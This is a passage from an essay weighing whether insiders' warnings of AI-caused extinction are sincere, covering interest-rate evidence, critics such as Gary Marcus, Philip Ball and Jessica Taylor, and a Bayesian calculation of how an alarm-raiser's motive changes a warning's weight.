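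In early 2023, real interest rates were low even on thirty-year loans. Halperin and his colleagues concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within that time. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise.

That is decent evidence of what investors in general believed in 2023. It is very little help in judging whether any particular researcher is sincere, because a few thousand believers own too small a share of the world's wealth to move an interest rate. Their failure to bet on rising rates doesn't show disbelief either, because they would profit only if other investors came to agree with them while there was still time to spend the winnings. Mowshowitz is skeptical of a plan that depends on this.

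The last two rows show that the test can reveal little about 2066. If the chance is spread evenly, it adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the interest rate, which changes in government borrowing could easily hide. If the danger is confined to the years around 2066, it adds nothing to the rate on a thirty-year bond, the longest the American government sells.

### Whether the alarm is manufactured

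According to Axios, other critics often accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to increase their own value and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

Coxon seems a poor target for this, since he gave up his Anthropic shares and told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks this protects him from accusations of profiting from the company. That protection is incomplete because he still owns shares in OpenAI, but if money were his main concern, he could have waited two months.

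The better-informed critics don't accuse the insiders of lying. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says there is good reason to think people at some of the companies believe what they say. He defends Coxon against personal attacks and values his post as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. But he argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" each time they hear that AI will kill everyone. He also says people who warn of extinction have never explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine would kill every last person.

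It is hard to tell how much of the investment came from the warnings, because investors could also see AI systems improving and customers paying for them. Marcus offers no way to separate these causes. Even if he is right and the warnings enriched the wrong people, they could still be true. His doubt about how extinction would happen challenges the 10% figure more directly, because it concerns the danger itself.

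In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry imposed the story of AI extinction on the public. He says technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and were so successful that they now seem to believe it themselves. He is dismayed that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best.

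Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on how societies respond to it. But his own history of the idea weakens the claim that the industry imposed it. He notes that Nick Bostrom set out the danger in *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and told the BBC in September 2026 that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable". Companies may well have found the idea useful, but they didn't invent it. Some people have given up money or position to warn about the danger.

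Raising alarm can also bring people status and recruits, even when it brings no profit. In "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019), Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people have an incentive to say advanced AI is close whether or not it is, because money and attention go to those who seem about to build it and to those who offer to protect everyone from it. She compared this with the 1980s, when Japan's Fifth Generation project promised a new kind of intelligent computer, other governments paid for rival programmes, and the results fell far short of the promises.

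The incentive she described is real, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. A group that recruits people by telling them there is little time will tend to fill up with people who find that convincing, and they will then reassure one another. Mowshowitz recalls an earlier episode in which, by one report, dozens of people held positions that made little physical sense. He thinks they had mostly picked up these positions from those around them, and he advises readers to consider whether the same thing is happening again.

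AI has improved faster since 2019 than most forecasters expected, which supports the short forecasts more than Taylor's comparison would suggest. Sceptics also have incentives. An academic who sounds alarmist may lose the respect of colleagues, and a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if people think the danger is remote.

A motive for alarm should change how much we learn from a warning, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose that, before hearing from any insider, someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. An honest insider would give a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. After such a warning, the estimate should rise to

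0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%.

An insider who profits from alarm might give the warning 95% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The same calculation then gives 5%, the starting probability. Discovering the motive therefore cancels the increase from the warning, but it is no reason to go below 5%. It doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and anyone trying to judge whether it is real needs evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's word.

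Forlini points out that Coxon's post described no particular decision or project that a regulator could act on, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Their criticism is fair, but it is more about how useful his warning was than about whether he meant it.

The date also affects this suspicion. Someone who wants donations or recruits within months gains little by predicting a catastrophe in 2066, so there is less reason to suspect the 35-year-old of inventing the danger for effect. But people can also have reasons to prefer a distant date. It lets an AI company keep building and a politician put off a difficult law, and it may let the 35-year-old feel serious about the future without having to do anything this year.
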